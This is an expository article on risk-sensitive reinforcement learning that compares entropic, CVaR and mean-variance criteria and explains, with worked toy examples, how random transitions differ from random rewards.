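# Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning When State Transitions Are Random

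## Returns, risk measures and the sources of randomness

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as it can. The usual goal is a high average total reward over many attempts, regardless of how widely single attempts vary around that average. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning also takes this variation into account. Prashanth and Fu (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search*, give the example of a commuter with an important early meeting, who may prefer a road that is slower on average if it rarely has huge delays.

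Returns can vary because rewards are random or because state transitions are random. If a road's toll changes from day to day, the reward is random, but only the driver's bill is affected. A bridge that is sometimes closed makes the transition random, since a closure leaves the driver somewhere else with other choices still to make. A good deal of work on risk-sensitive learning assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that transitions are deterministic.

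### Decisions in sequence

The agent's problem is standardly modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP), which the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes as a loop. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. One step later, it receives a numerical reward and enters a new state. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include everything from the past that affects those probabilities. A policy assigns to each state an action or a set of probabilities over actions. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end state, and its return is the total reward. Tasks with no natural end commonly use discounting, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, with γ between 0 and 1.

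Prashanth and Fu give a small example that shows all the parts of the problem. A spider hunts a fly along a line of integers, and the state is the distance between them. In each step the fly jumps one unit left or right, with probability p for each direction, and otherwise stays put. The spider always jumps towards the fly when it is two or more units away, but at a distance of one it can either jump or stay still. If each step gives a reward of −1, the return is minus the number of steps the hunt takes.

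A value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy π. What makes it computable is the Bellman equation, which ties the value of a state s to the values of the states s′ that may follow:

$$v(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big]$$

The value of a state is the reward for the next action plus the (discounted) average value of the state that follows. Suppose a spider always jumps when it is one unit from the fly, with p = 1/4 and no discounting. Half the time the fly stays put and the hunt ends; otherwise, the two are one unit apart again. So v(1) = −1 + ½ × 0 + ½ × v(1), which gives v(1) = −2, or two steps on average. If the spider sat still for one step first, the value would be about −2.7, so jumping is better, and Prashanth and Fu find that it stays better as long as p is below 1/3. Finding the best policy, rather than evaluating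 a given one, requires replacing the average over the policy's actions with a maximum over all actions.

Two steps is only the average, though. One hunt in eight takes more than three, and v contains no trace of that. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, keep the information by writing a Bellman equation for the random return Z itself:

$$Z(s,a)\overset{D}{=}R(s,a)+\gamma Z(S',A')$$

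The D over the equals sign means that the two sides have the same probability distribution. R is the reward, which may be random, and S′ and A′ are the next state and action.

### Where the spread comes from

Bellemare and colleagues identify three sources of randomness in this equation: the reward, the transition, and the return from the next step onward. The list gets longer if we follow that return through a whole episode and also count the start of the episode and anything the agent may not know.

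- The starting state. Each episode may begin from one standard state or from a random draw, and a spider that starts nine units away will usually need longer than one that starts at two.
- The agent's own sampling of actions. A policy may leave the choice to chance, for instance by jumping only 80% of the time.
- Reward noise, meaning randomness in the reward paid for a state and action, which does not change the next state. The varying toll is an example.
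- Transition noise, meaning randomness in which state follows a given state and action. If the spider always jumps, this accounts for all the spread in hunts that start at a distance of one: every step costs exactly 1, and only the fly's movements vary.
- Ignorance of the environment. The spider may not know p.

Any one of these sources of randomness can spread the returns on its own. *The Potential of the Return Distribution for Exploration in RL* (2018) uses environments with deterministic transitions and rewards, where the return still has a distribution only because the policy picks its actions at random. So a method that models the distribution of returns may never have been tested on random transitions.

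Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014) point out in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* that an agent maximising only the average return loses nothing if each random reward is replaced with its mean. A risk-sensitive agent would miss a real source of risk, so they give the reward its own noise variable, drawn independently of the next state. Some random rewards are not independent of the next state. In the textbook chapter, a can-collecting robot is penalised by 3 if its battery runs out during a search. The penalty is random only because the transition is random.

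The sources in this list can also be divided more broadly into aleatoric uncertainty, which is chance in the process itself, and epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance that more data would reduce. Papers differ slightly in what they count as aleatoric. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) includes random transitions and the agent's random actions, and *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (Özalp, 2026) adds random rewards. Suppose the spider knows only that p is either 0.1 or 0.4. If it always jumps, a hunt from one unit away takes 1.25 steps on average when p is 0.1 and 5 when p is 0.4. Watching the fly for long enough would show which value is correct, but the length of a hunt would still vary by chance.

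Luis and colleagues treat the transition probabilities themselves as random, with a distribution that reflects the data so far. Episodes simulated this way mix uncertainty about the probabilities with the chance in the transitions. Averaging the returns under each candidate set of probabilities gives a distribution over values, which narrows as data come in. Bellemare and colleagues instead study the distribution of returns, which describes the chance in the interaction and would remain just as wide for an agent that knew everything about its environment.

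Aleatoric uncertainty can sometimes be reduced, though textbook definitions often call it irreducible. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classification, notes that measuring additional features can reduce it. The same is true of transitions. A spider that could see the fly tense its legs would face less transition noise in the same world, so whether a task has random transitions depends partly on what its designer put into the state. Özalp describes how, while an agent is still changing its policy, small errors in its value estimates make its training targets fluctuate even in a deterministic environment. Özalp's method treats this fluctuation as aleatoric too, so a learned estimate of spread is weak evidence that the environment itself is random.

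### Three ways to score a gamble

A risk measure boils the distribution of the return, here G, down to one number that the agent can maximise. The simplest takes the mean and subtracts a penalty for variance:

$$\mathbb{E}[G]-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(G)$$

The weight λ sets how strongly the mean-variance criterion penalises variance. The criterion comes from finance, where Harry Markowitz proposed it in 1952. Prashanth and Fu object that penalising variance also penalises unexpectedly good results. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) nevertheless prefers the criterion for manufacturing and process control, because variance is close to what engineers already mean by process variability.

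Conditional value at risk (CVaR) looks only at the bad end. It is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q_u(G)\,du$$

Here q_u is the u-quantile, roughly the level below which the return falls with probability u. At α = 1 this is the ordinary mean, and as α shrinks towards 0 it approaches the worst case. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, also give a form that replaces the integral with a search over a threshold η. With the sign set for returns, it is

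$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G)=\max_\eta\Big\{\eta-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta-G,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

The α-quantile of the return is an optimal choice of η. Much of the literature treats CVaR as a loss, where smaller is better. CVaR is also called expected shortfall, average value at risk and superquantile.

The third measure is the entropic value:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta G}\big]$$

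The risk parameter β multiplies the return. Negative β is risk-averse and positive β is risk-seeking, as in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (Granados and Pacheco, 2026). Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz use the opposite sign. When β is negative, the exponential is large for low returns and tiny for high ones, so bad outcomes dominate the average. Taking the logarithm and dividing by β then converts this average back to the units of reward. The result is a certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the agent would accept in exchange for the gamble.

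For β near zero, the entropic value is almost a mean-variance score. To see this, expand the exponential to second order, so that the expectation becomes 1 + βE[G] + ½β²E[G²]. Taking the logarithm, again to second order, gives βE[G] + ½β²(E[G²] − E[G]²), and the bracket is the variance. Dividing by β leaves

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta G}\big]\approx\mathbb{E}[G]+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(G)$$

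At β = 0, the measure is just the mean. Further from zero, it also reflects the skew and higher moments of the distribution. *Beyond Expectation* (2026) describes this as an advantage over mean-variance scores, and adds that CVaR, although it focuses on the tail, is notoriously hard to optimise over a sequence of decisions.

The field began with the entropic value. Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, showed how to maximise the certainty equivalent of the rewards from an MDP, using one procedure for processes of finite length and another for those that run forever. They assumed "constant risk sensitivity", meaning that adding a fixed amount to every outcome raises the entropic value by that amount and changes no preference between gambles. According to Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, this paper gave the subject its name, and many authors still use "risk-sensitive"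 to mean the entropic value specifically.

As written, all three formulas are static risk measures because they are applied once, to the return of a whole episode. Nested risk applies a measure at every step and can rank policies differently.

### A choice between three arms

Granados, Ebrahimi and Pacheco (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Variational Actor-Critic*, illustrate the effect of β with an MDP that has a single decision. The agent picks one of three arms, collects the reward, and the episode ends. One arm is a long shot that pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. Another pays 4 or 0 with equal chance. The last always pays 1. (Their risk parameter is the reciprocal of β, but the two coincide at 1 and −1.)

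| Arm | Mean | Variance | Mean − ½ variance | CVaR, worst half | Entropic value, β = −1 | Entropic value, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0 | 1 | 9 | −3.5 | 0 | 0.11 | 7.7 |
| 4 or 0 with equal chance | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 3.3 |
| 1 for certain | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the 4-or-0 arm at β = −1, the average of e⁰ = 1 and e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.018 is 0.509, and the entropic value is minus the logarithm of that, or 0.67. For the long shot at β = 1, the rare prize contributes 0.1 × e¹⁰, about 2,203, and the zero outcomes contribute only 0.9. The entropic value is the logarithm of the sum, which is 7.7.

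An agent that maximises the mean takes the 4-or-0 arm, a risk-averse agent with β = −1 takes the certain 1, and a risk-seeking agent with β = 1 takes the long shot. The 4-or-0 arm remains the best choice for every β between about −0.61 and 0.19, so a mildly risk-averse agent chooses the same arm as a risk-neutral one.

The table also shows how accurate the small-β expansion is. At β = −1 the expansion equals the mean minus half the variance, which the table lists in its own column. It gives −3.5 for the long shot, even though the worst outcome is 0 and the true entropic value always lies between the worst and best outcomes. The expansion is much more accurate at β = −0.1. It gives 1.80 for the 4-or-0 arm, which matches the exact value to two decimals, and 0.55 for the long shot, whose exact value is 0.65.

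CVaR over the worst half of outcomes is zero for both gambles, because neither pays anything there. The certain arm has the highest CVaR until α reaches two thirds, after which the 4-or-0 arm does. The long shot doesn't rank first at any α, because CVaR has no risk-seeking setting.

Only the rewards are random in this example. Each arm ends the episode whatever reward it gives, so the agent has nothing left to decide after a lucky or unlucky draw. If an arm instead led at random to one of two further states, the agent could choose its next action based on which state it reached, and its score for the arm would have to account for those later choices. It is an open question how much of risk-sensitive learning still works when transitions are random.

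## How reward noise and transition noise differ

Whether the randomness comes from rewards or transitions hardly matters in a gamble with a single decision, but it matters when an episode has several steps. *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Théate and Ernst, 2022) illustrates the difference with two toy grid worlds. In one, moves always succeed but the reward at a goal is random. In the other, a random wind pushes the agent off course. An agent maximizing the entropic value can account for the reward noise one step at a time, but to account for the wind it must also consider the rewards that could follow from each state it might reach.

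### Reward noise needs one correction per step

Suppose that transitions are deterministic and that the noise in each reward is independent of the noise in all the others. A fixed sequence of actions then follows a single known path, and the return G is the sum of the rewards r₁, r₂ and so on along it. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and the expectation of a product of independent factors is the product of their expectations. Taking the logarithm turns the product back into a sum:

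$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta G}\big]=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\prod_t\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta r_t}\big]=\sum_t\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta r_t}\big]$$

Each term on the right depends on only one state and one action, so the agent can replace each random reward with its entropic value and then solve an ordinary task without risk.

For Gaussian noise with variance σ², the corrected reward is the mean plus βσ²/2. This formula has the same form as the small-β expansion, but for Gaussian noise it is exact at every β. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (Noorani, Mavridis and Baras, 2022) also uses the expansion to explain the entropic value. At β = −0.5, a road with mean reward −10 and variance 8 counts as −12. A slower road with mean −11 and variance 1 counts as −11.25, so the agent takes the slower road.

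Cominetti and Torrico (2013), in *Additive consistency of risk measures and its application to risk-averse routing*, apply the same idea to drivers who face random travel times. If the times on different roads are independent, a risk-averse driver can give each road a corrected length and run any standard shortest-path algorithm. (They work with costs, so their positive β is the risk-averse one.)

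Most other risk measures don't split like this. Cominetti and Torrico's additive consistency requires that a driver who prefers one route to another still prefer it after the same independent stretch of road is added to both. Scoring routes by mean time plus one standard deviation violates this requirement. In their example, one route has a mean of 11 and a variance of 1, and another has a mean of 10 and a variance of 5. The first scores 12 and the second 12.24, so the driver takes the first. If both routes then continue along a shared road with a mean of 10 and a variance of 2, the totals become 22.73 and 22.65, and the driver switches to the second route.

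CVaR fails in the same way, because for Gaussian travel times it equals the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. Cominetti and Torrico prove that, within two broad families of risk measures (distorted risk measures and rank-dependent utilities), only the entropic ones are additively consistent. Mean-variance scores lie outside those families and are additive for independent rewards, because the variances add. But they can rank an outcome above an alternative that is never worse. For example, if one trip's time T is uniform between 0 and 1 and a second trip's time is always halfway between T and 1, the second trip is never shorter but varies less, so it scores better when the penalty on variance is large enough.

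Discounting multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, which scales its mean by γᵗ but its Gaussian risk correction by γ²ᵗ. Risk therefore matters less relative to the mean for more distant rewards, and a risk-averse agent may change its choice over time even though the options stay the same. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz give an example in which a risk-averse decision maker chooses every other period between two independent gambles with means of 2 and 1.4. The decision maker prefers the lower-mean gamble only while the discount weight is above about 0.456. The weight is 1 at the first choice and ¼ at the second, so the decision maker takes the lower-mean gamble once and the higher-mean gamble at every later choice.

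### Transition noise needs the values of later states

Now let the next state be random and keep the reward r fixed. Write G′ for the return after this step and V(s′) for the entropic value of everything that follows state s′. With no discounting, the entropic value of taking action a in state s is

$$Q(s,a)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta(r+G')}\big]=r+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta G'}\big]=r+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[e^{\beta V(s')}\big]$$

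The fixed reward comes out of the exponential as a constant. The last step is to group the possible futures by their starting state, s′. By the definition of V, the average of exp(βG′) over all futures from s′ is exp(βV(s′)). The result is the entropic Bellman equation, which has a log-expectation where the ordinary equation has an average.

Granados and Pacheco pair it with a similar equation for policies that choose actions at random, V(s) = (1/β) log E[exp(βQ(s,a))], so a risk-averse agent also penalizes randomness in its own choice of actions. To find the best policy, a planner instead sets V(s) to the highest Q(s,a). *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) credits Howard and Matheson with the Bellman equation. It notes that, as a result of this equation, value iteration, which applies the equation repeatedly until the values converge, can find an optimal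 policy, and that there is an optimal policy that remains optimal in every subproblem. A planner that knows the transition probabilities can compute the log-expectation directly, but estimating it from samples is harder.

If the reward is also noisy, Shen and colleagues define their risk measures on the next state and the reward noise together. When the noise is independent of the next state, the entropic value still splits into two terms. The reward term becomes the corrected reward, and the next-state term is unchanged. The can-collecting robot's penalty depends on the next state, so its value does not split and the reward has to stay inside the exponential with V(s′).

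To correct a reward, the agent needs only the distribution of that reward. The transition term also depends on how far apart the values of the possible next states are, since for small β it is roughly the mean of V(s′) plus β/2 times the variance of V(s′). If all the possible next states have the same value, the transition needs no correction, however random it is.

These values also depend on what the agent does later. Suppose a bridge is open half the time, and the reward is minus the travel time in units of five minutes. The rest of the trip takes 2 units if the bridge is open and 12 if it is closed. The mean is −7, but at β = −0.5 the entropic value is −10.6, a correction of about −3.6. If the driver then finds a shortcut that reduces the closed-bridge time from 12 to 8, the mean rises to −5 and the entropic value to −6.7, so the correction shrinks to about −1.7. Neither the bridge nor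 the reward for driving up to it has changed. The shortcut is worth 2 units to a risk-neutral driver and 3.9 to this one, because it helps in the case that dominates the exponential average.

So the agent can correct rewards once, before it starts planning, but must recompute the transition correction whenever the later policy changes. This may be why some theoretical work leaves out reward noise. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies a nested version of the entropic value, assumes a deterministic reward between 0 and 1 for each state and action. This assumption loses little generality if reward noise is independent and its distribution is known, because the corrected reward is also a fixed number.

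The spider and the fly show how strong the effect can be. For the spider that always jumps, with even odds of ending the hunt at each step, the entropic Bellman equation gives

$$V(1)=-1+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big(\tfrac12+\tfrac12 e^{\beta V(1)}\Big)$$

At β = −0.5 the solution is about −3.1, compared with a mean of −2. As β approaches −0.69 (minus the logarithm of 2), V(1) falls without limit. Each extra step halves the probability of a hunt that long, but when β is below −0.69, it more than doubles the exponential weight on that hunt, so a spider with such a β would rate the hunt as infinitely bad.

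### A recursion for the variance

The variance of the return splits in a similar way, by the law of total variance. For any random quantities X and Y, Var(X) = E[Var(X | Y)] + Var(E[X | Y]). The first term is the average variance of X that remains once Y is known, and the second is the variance in the mean of X as Y varies.

Li (2026), in *The Variance of Thought*, applies the law twice, first taking the action as Y and then the next state. Adding independent reward noise to Li's result gives

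$$\mathrm{Var}(G\mid s)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_a\big(Q(s,a)\big)}_{\text{policy}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_a\big[\mathrm{Var}(r\mid s,a)\big]}_{\text{reward}}+\underbrace{\gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}_a\big[\mathrm{Var}_{s'}\big(V(s')\big)\big]}_{\text{transition}}+\gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(G'\mid s')\big]$$

Here Q and V are ordinary expected returns, not entropic values. The policy term comes from the agent's sampling of actions. The last term is the variance from later steps, and the same formula applies to it one step later. When transitions are deterministic, the transition term is zero because only one next state is possible, so its value doesn't vary.

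Li assumes a fixed reward for each transition, so a single "environmental" term replaces the separate reward and transition terms. The paper's main case is a language model that solves a problem by writing one token at a time. The next state is the text so far plus the chosen token, so transitions are deterministic and all the variance comes from the model's choices. Li also considers agents in random environments, where an unexpectedly high return could come from either the action or the environment. Separating the two requires repeated runs from the same state and action, and Li regards how many runs are needed as an important open problem.

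Other papers group the terms of the same recursion differently. *RUDDER* (2018), a paper on delayed rewards, starts from a state and action and splits the variance into an immediate part from the reward, a local part from the next state and next action together, and an expected part still to come. The local part is zero only if both the transitions and the policy are deterministic. *RUDDER* credits the version with fixed rewards to Matthew Sobel's 1982 work. With fixed rewards and a deterministic policy, all the variance comes from the transitions. *UCB Momentum Q-learning* (2021) shows that the variance of the undiscounted return is then the expected sum, along the path, of the variances of the next state's value.

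The spider is an example of this. From a distance of one, the next state is worth 0 or −2 with equal probability, so its value has a variance of 1. Half the time the hunt continues from the same position, so the total variance V satisfies V = 1 + V/2, which gives V = 2.

### Ten payments and one coin flip

In both of the following tasks, the agent receives ten payments, each either +1 or −1. In the first task, an independent coin flip determines each payment, and transitions are deterministic. In the second, a single coin flip at the start sends the agent down one of two roads. All ten payments are +1 on the good road and −1 on the bad road.

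Seen from the start, the reward at each step has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in both tasks, and the mean return is 0. The distributions of returns are very different, though, because the return in the second task is always either +10 or −10.

| | Ten independent payments | One flip fixes all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 0 | 0 |
| Variance of each payment | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of the return | 10 | 100 |
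| Chance of the worst return, −10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 2 |
| CVaR, worst half | −2.5 | −10 |
| Entropic value, β = −0.1 | −0.5 | −4.3 |
| Entropic value, β = −0.5 | −2.4 | −8.6 |

In the first task, the variance recursion adds a reward term of 1 at each of the ten steps. In the second, it adds a single transition term of 100, the variance from taking either a road worth +10 or a road worth −10, because nothing after that transition is random.

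The per-step split gives the correct entropic value for the independent payments. At β = −0.5, a single payment is worth −2 × log(½e^0.5 + ½e^−0.5), or about −0.24, and ten are worth −2.4. The same calculation would give −2.4 for the second task, because each payment taken alone has the same distribution, but the true value is −2 × log(½e⁵ + ½e⁻⁵), or −8.6. An agent that corrected the rewards and ignored the transition would account for only about a quarter of the penalty.

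Some methods deliberately measure risk one step at a time. In *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019) penalise the variance of single rewards over the states the agent visits, which they call reward volatility. This is much easier to optimise than the variance of the return because it leaves out correlations between rewards at different times, but the two tasks here differ only in those correlations. Bisi and colleagues prove that the variance of the return is at most the volatility divided by (1 − γ)². For ten undiscounted payments, the corresponding limit is 10² times the per-step variance, or 100, which is exactly the variance of the return in the single coin flip task.

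Reward volatility can also be high when the return carries no risk. If the policy, transitions and rewards are all deterministic, the return has zero variance, but individual rewards along the path may still differ. *An Alternative to Variance* (2023) treats this as a flaw, since raising a guaranteed reward at the goal changes the measured risk without making the return less certain. Bisi and colleagues partly intend this behavior, because they have in mind a trading desk that monitors its positions daily and wants to avoid large swings even if they cancel out by the end of the year. That goal is reasonable, but it differs from controlling the spread of the return.

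### What an agent can learn along the way

So far the agent has had no decisions to make. Now suppose that it must take the first payment but may stop after any payment, with β still −0.5.

When the payments are independent, each further payment is worth −0.24, so the agent stops after the first. It stops whether that payment was +1 or −1, because the result carries no information about the next. Its value is −0.24, the same as that of a plan made in advance to stop after one payment.

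When one flip determines every payment, the first payment shows the agent which road it is on. An agent with a closed-loop policy continues on the good road and stops on the bad one, so it ends with either +10 or −1. The mean is 4.5 and the entropic value is +0.38. An open-loop plan can't use this information, so its best option is to stop after one payment, which gives the same entropic value as before, −0.24.

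The option to stop therefore reverses a risk-averse agent's ranking of the two tasks. The single coin flip is far worse if the agent can't stop, but better if it can. The option also helps a risk-neutral agent, which gains 4.5 on average in the second task and nothing in the first. Transition noise does more harm than reward noise when the agent can't respond, but it also gives the agent information it can act on.

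With deterministic transitions and independent reward noise, a fixed plan can achieve as high an entropic value as any closed-loop policy, because rewards already received only multiply exp(βG) by a constant, which doesn't change the ranking of the remaining options. A benchmark whose only randomness is independent reward noise therefore can't test whether a risk-sensitive agent responds well to surprises.

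The difference between reward noise and transition noise depends on the risk measure. *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2011) studies an agent that maximises the probability of reaching a target return. In the paper's example, the first step pays +1 or −1 with equal chance and always leads to the same state, where the agent chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that pays +1 or −2 with equal chance. If the target is a total of at least 0, always choosing the same option succeeds half the time. An agent that takes the sure 0 after +1 and gambles after −1 succeeds 75% of the time.

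The first payment is pure reward noise and carries no information about the gamble, but it changes how much the agent still needs. In this example, though, the gamble has the higher entropic value when β is above about 0.48, and the sure 0 has the higher value when β is below that, whatever the first payment was.

The difference also depends on whether the reward noise is independent from step to step. If tolls are either high all day or low all day, the driver can predict the next toll from the first, and the noise behaves like the single coin flip even though the road layout never changes. The day's toll level then belongs in the state, and its random draw counts as part of the starting state or as a transition.

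### Unknown parameters are a different problem

A shared coin flip also resembles an unknown parameter, which has one value that affects every step. Not knowing that value is a form of epistemic uncertainty. *Quantile Markov Decision Processes* (Li, Zhong and Brandeau, 2017) calls it model uncertainty and cites *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (Delage and Mannor, 2010).

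Delage and Mannor assume that the agent doesn't know the true rewards or transition probabilities and has only a distribution over them. Under their percentile criteria, the best policy is the one whose expected return exceeds the highest possible level with a given probability, such as 90%, under that distribution. They find that some forms of uncertainty about rewards and transitions lead to problems that can be solved efficiently, while others lead to problems that are "highly intractable".

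A Gaussian belief about the rewards is one of the tractable cases. If the transition probabilities are known, a policy determines d(s,a), the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes each action in each state. Its expected return is the sum of d(s,a) × r(s,a), which is linear in the unknown rewards. With a Gaussian belief that has mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ, the level that the expected return exceeds with 90% probability is

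$$d^{\top}\mu-1.28\sqrt{d^{\top}\Sigma\,d}$$

Standard convex solvers can maximise this over all achievable d. If the transition probabilities are unknown, d is uncertain too, because an error in one probability changes how often the agent reaches every later state. Percentile optimisation is then NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. Some forms of reward uncertainty also make the problem hard, so its difficulty doesn't depend only on whether the rewards or the transitions are uncertain.

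Delage and Mannor's agent tries to limit the risk from errors in the parameters, but is neutral towards chance in the environment. Xu and Mannor explain the difference by imagining many identical machines that share the same unknown parameters. Good and bad luck on single machines averages out across the fleet, while an error in a shared parameter affects every machine at once.

Xu and Mannor add that these techniques do not extend to the randomness that remains when the agent knows every parameter. Even then, maximising the probability that a single run reaches a target is NP-hard. Their proof uses fixed rewards and random transitions to encode the knapsack problem, in which someone chooses items of different values and weights to fit in a bag. Taking an item of weight w earns its value, but the agent continues safely only with probability 2⁻ʷ, so a limit on total weight becomes a limit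 on the risk of failure.

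## Rewriting random transitions as random rewards

An agent can correct for independent reward noise one step at a time, but to correct for random transitions it needs the values of all the states that may follow. To simplify the problem, a planner can rewrite random transitions as random rewards in several ways, each of which is exact for some purposes and badly wrong for others. It can include the value of the next state in the reward for a single step, average each reward over the possible next states, draw all the random numbers in advance, or treat a whole sequence of actions as one gamble.

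One good test case is a small game in which a fair coin flip sends the agent into a left or a right room. In either room, the agent can try a left key, try a right key, or take a safe payment of 6. The key that matches the room pays 10 and the other pays nothing. Although the transition is random, an agent that looks at the room before choosing a key gets 10 every time, so its return carries no risk.

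### Folding the next state into the payment

Everything that follows an action can be treated as a single random reward, r + γV(s′). If V is the expected return under the later policy, the mean of this reward is the correct expected return. If V is the entropic value and there is no discounting, the reward has the correct entropic value, by the entropic Bellman equation. With discounting, V(s′) must be computed with βγ in place of β, because the later return is multiplied by γ.

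The random reward is correct only for the later policy used to compute V. If the agent always tries the left key, the left room is worth 10 and the right room 0, so the coin flip is a gamble. If the agent matches the key to the room, both rooms are worth 10, so the same flip gives a certain reward. A planner that computes the rewards under one policy and keeps them after the policy changes will get the risk wrong.

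A payment can also be right for one measure and wrong for another. When the spider that always jumps is one unit from the fly, its next step amounts to a payment of −1 or −3 with equal probability. This payment has the same mean as the return but only half its variance, because it leaves out the randomness of later steps.

For many risk measures, a single number per state is not enough. In *Risk-Aware Decision Making and Dynamic Programming*, Defourny, Ernst and Wehenkel give the example of an agent that wants the highest mean return, provided the return is positive at least half the time. Its best first action leads to state A with probability 0.2 and to state B with probability 0.8. In A, a bold action yields +10 with probability 0.2 and a cautious action yields +1 with probability 0.6; both yield −1 otherwise. In B, a cautious action gives a positive return with probability 0.6.

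The best policy without randomised choices is bold in A and cautious in B. Being bold in A usually fails, but the agent is rarely there, so the overall chance of a positive return is 52%, with a mean of 1.12. If the 50% requirement applied to A and B separately, the mean would fall to 0.92. The right action in A depends on how likely the agent was to land in B instead, and a value attached to A alone can't include that probability.

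Defourny and colleagues conclude that step-by-step planning is exact mainly for measures of the form f⁻¹(E[f(G)]), where f is an increasing function. The mean and the entropic value have this form. The probability of reaching a target also allows step-by-step planning, but the state must generally include the reward accumulated so far.

### Averaging the reward over next states

Some rewards depend on the next state. A shop's income for the day, for instance, depends on how much stock is left in the evening. A common simplification replaces such a reward with its average:

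$$\bar r(s,a)=\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,r(s,a,s')$$

Averaging the reward over next states doesn't affect the mean return, because the ordinary Bellman equation uses only the average reward. Ma and Yu (2018), in *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, point out that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the expected return of each action from experience, makes this simplification implicitly. But risk also depends on how much the reward varies and on which reward comes with which next state, and averaging discards that information.

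The shop example comes from Ma and Yu (2016), *Transition-based versus State-based Reward Functions for MDPs with Value-at-Risk*. The shop holds at most two units, starts empty and trades for two days. An order costs 4 plus 2 per unit, each sale brings in 8, and each unit left at the end is worth 1. Daily demand is 0, 1 or 2 units with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. If the empty shop orders two units, it pays 8 and earns 0, 8 or 16, so the reward for the day is −8, 0 or 8. Averaging replaces this random reward with a fixed reward of 0.

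With either version of the reward, the policy with the highest mean return orders two units when the shop is empty and nothing otherwise. The mean return is also the same, at 5.625, but the risk is very different. (Ma and Yu print 6.5625 for the mean, but their parameters give 5.625.)

| | Actual rewards | Averaged rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 5.625 | 5.625 |
| Lowest and highest return | −6 and 16 | 0 and 10 |
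| Variance of the return | 25.2 | 8.7 |
| CVaR, worst quarter | −0.75 | 1 |
| Entropic value, β = −0.1 | 4.3 | 5.2 |
| Best chance of a return of at least 9 | 31.25% | 18.75% |
| Best chance of a return of at least 7.5 | 68.75% | 25% |

The two target probabilities are Ma and Yu's results for the best policy in each case. The other rows follow from their parameters and use the policy with the highest mean.

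To find the best chance of reaching a target, Ma and Yu add the running total to the state and replace all the rewards with a single final reward of 1 if the total reaches the target and 0 if not. The mean of that reward is the probability of reaching the target. Suppose the shop starts the second day with one unit and a total of 0. If it needs 7.5, it can try to sell that unit for 8, which works 75% of the time. With averaged rewards, the same choice always pays 6, plus at most 1 for an unsold unit, so the total never reaches 7.5. This accounts for most of the gap between 68.75% and 25%.

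Averaging made the shop look less risky, and Ma and Yu found the same in a longer version of the problem. They explain that averaging removes the variation of each reward around its mean. This is true of single rewards, but averaging can also make the return look more variable than it is. Suppose one step either pays 10 and leaves the agent with a debt of 10, or pays nothing and leaves no debt, with equal chance. The return is always 0. Averaging the reward to 5 makes the return appear to be either −5 or 5, so a planner would treat a constant return as risky.

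### Drawing the noise in advance

Any random transition can be split into a fixed rule and a random number ξ:

$$s'=h(s,a,\xi)$$

If an action leads to one state with probability ⅓ and to another with probability ⅔, ξ can be a uniform draw between 0 and 1, and the rule picks the first state whenever ξ is at most ⅓. In physical systems, the randomness is often already separate from the rule. Quer and Ribera Borrell (2023), in *Connecting Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning*, study a particle that slides down a landscape while random kicks disturb it. The controller can add a push but cannot affect the kicks.

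In *PEGASUS*, Ng and Jordan (2000) use this split to make every transition deterministic. They add an infinite sequence of random numbers to the state, which becomes (s, ξ₁, ξ₂, …). Taking action a then uses up ξ₁ and always leads to (h(s,a,ξ₁), ξ₂, ξ₃, …), so the only remaining randomness is in the starting state.

Ng and Jordan allow only policies that depend on s but not on the stored numbers. Under such a policy, each sequence of ordinary states has the same probability as in the original task, so the expected return is the same. The risk is also the same, because the whole distribution of returns is unchanged.

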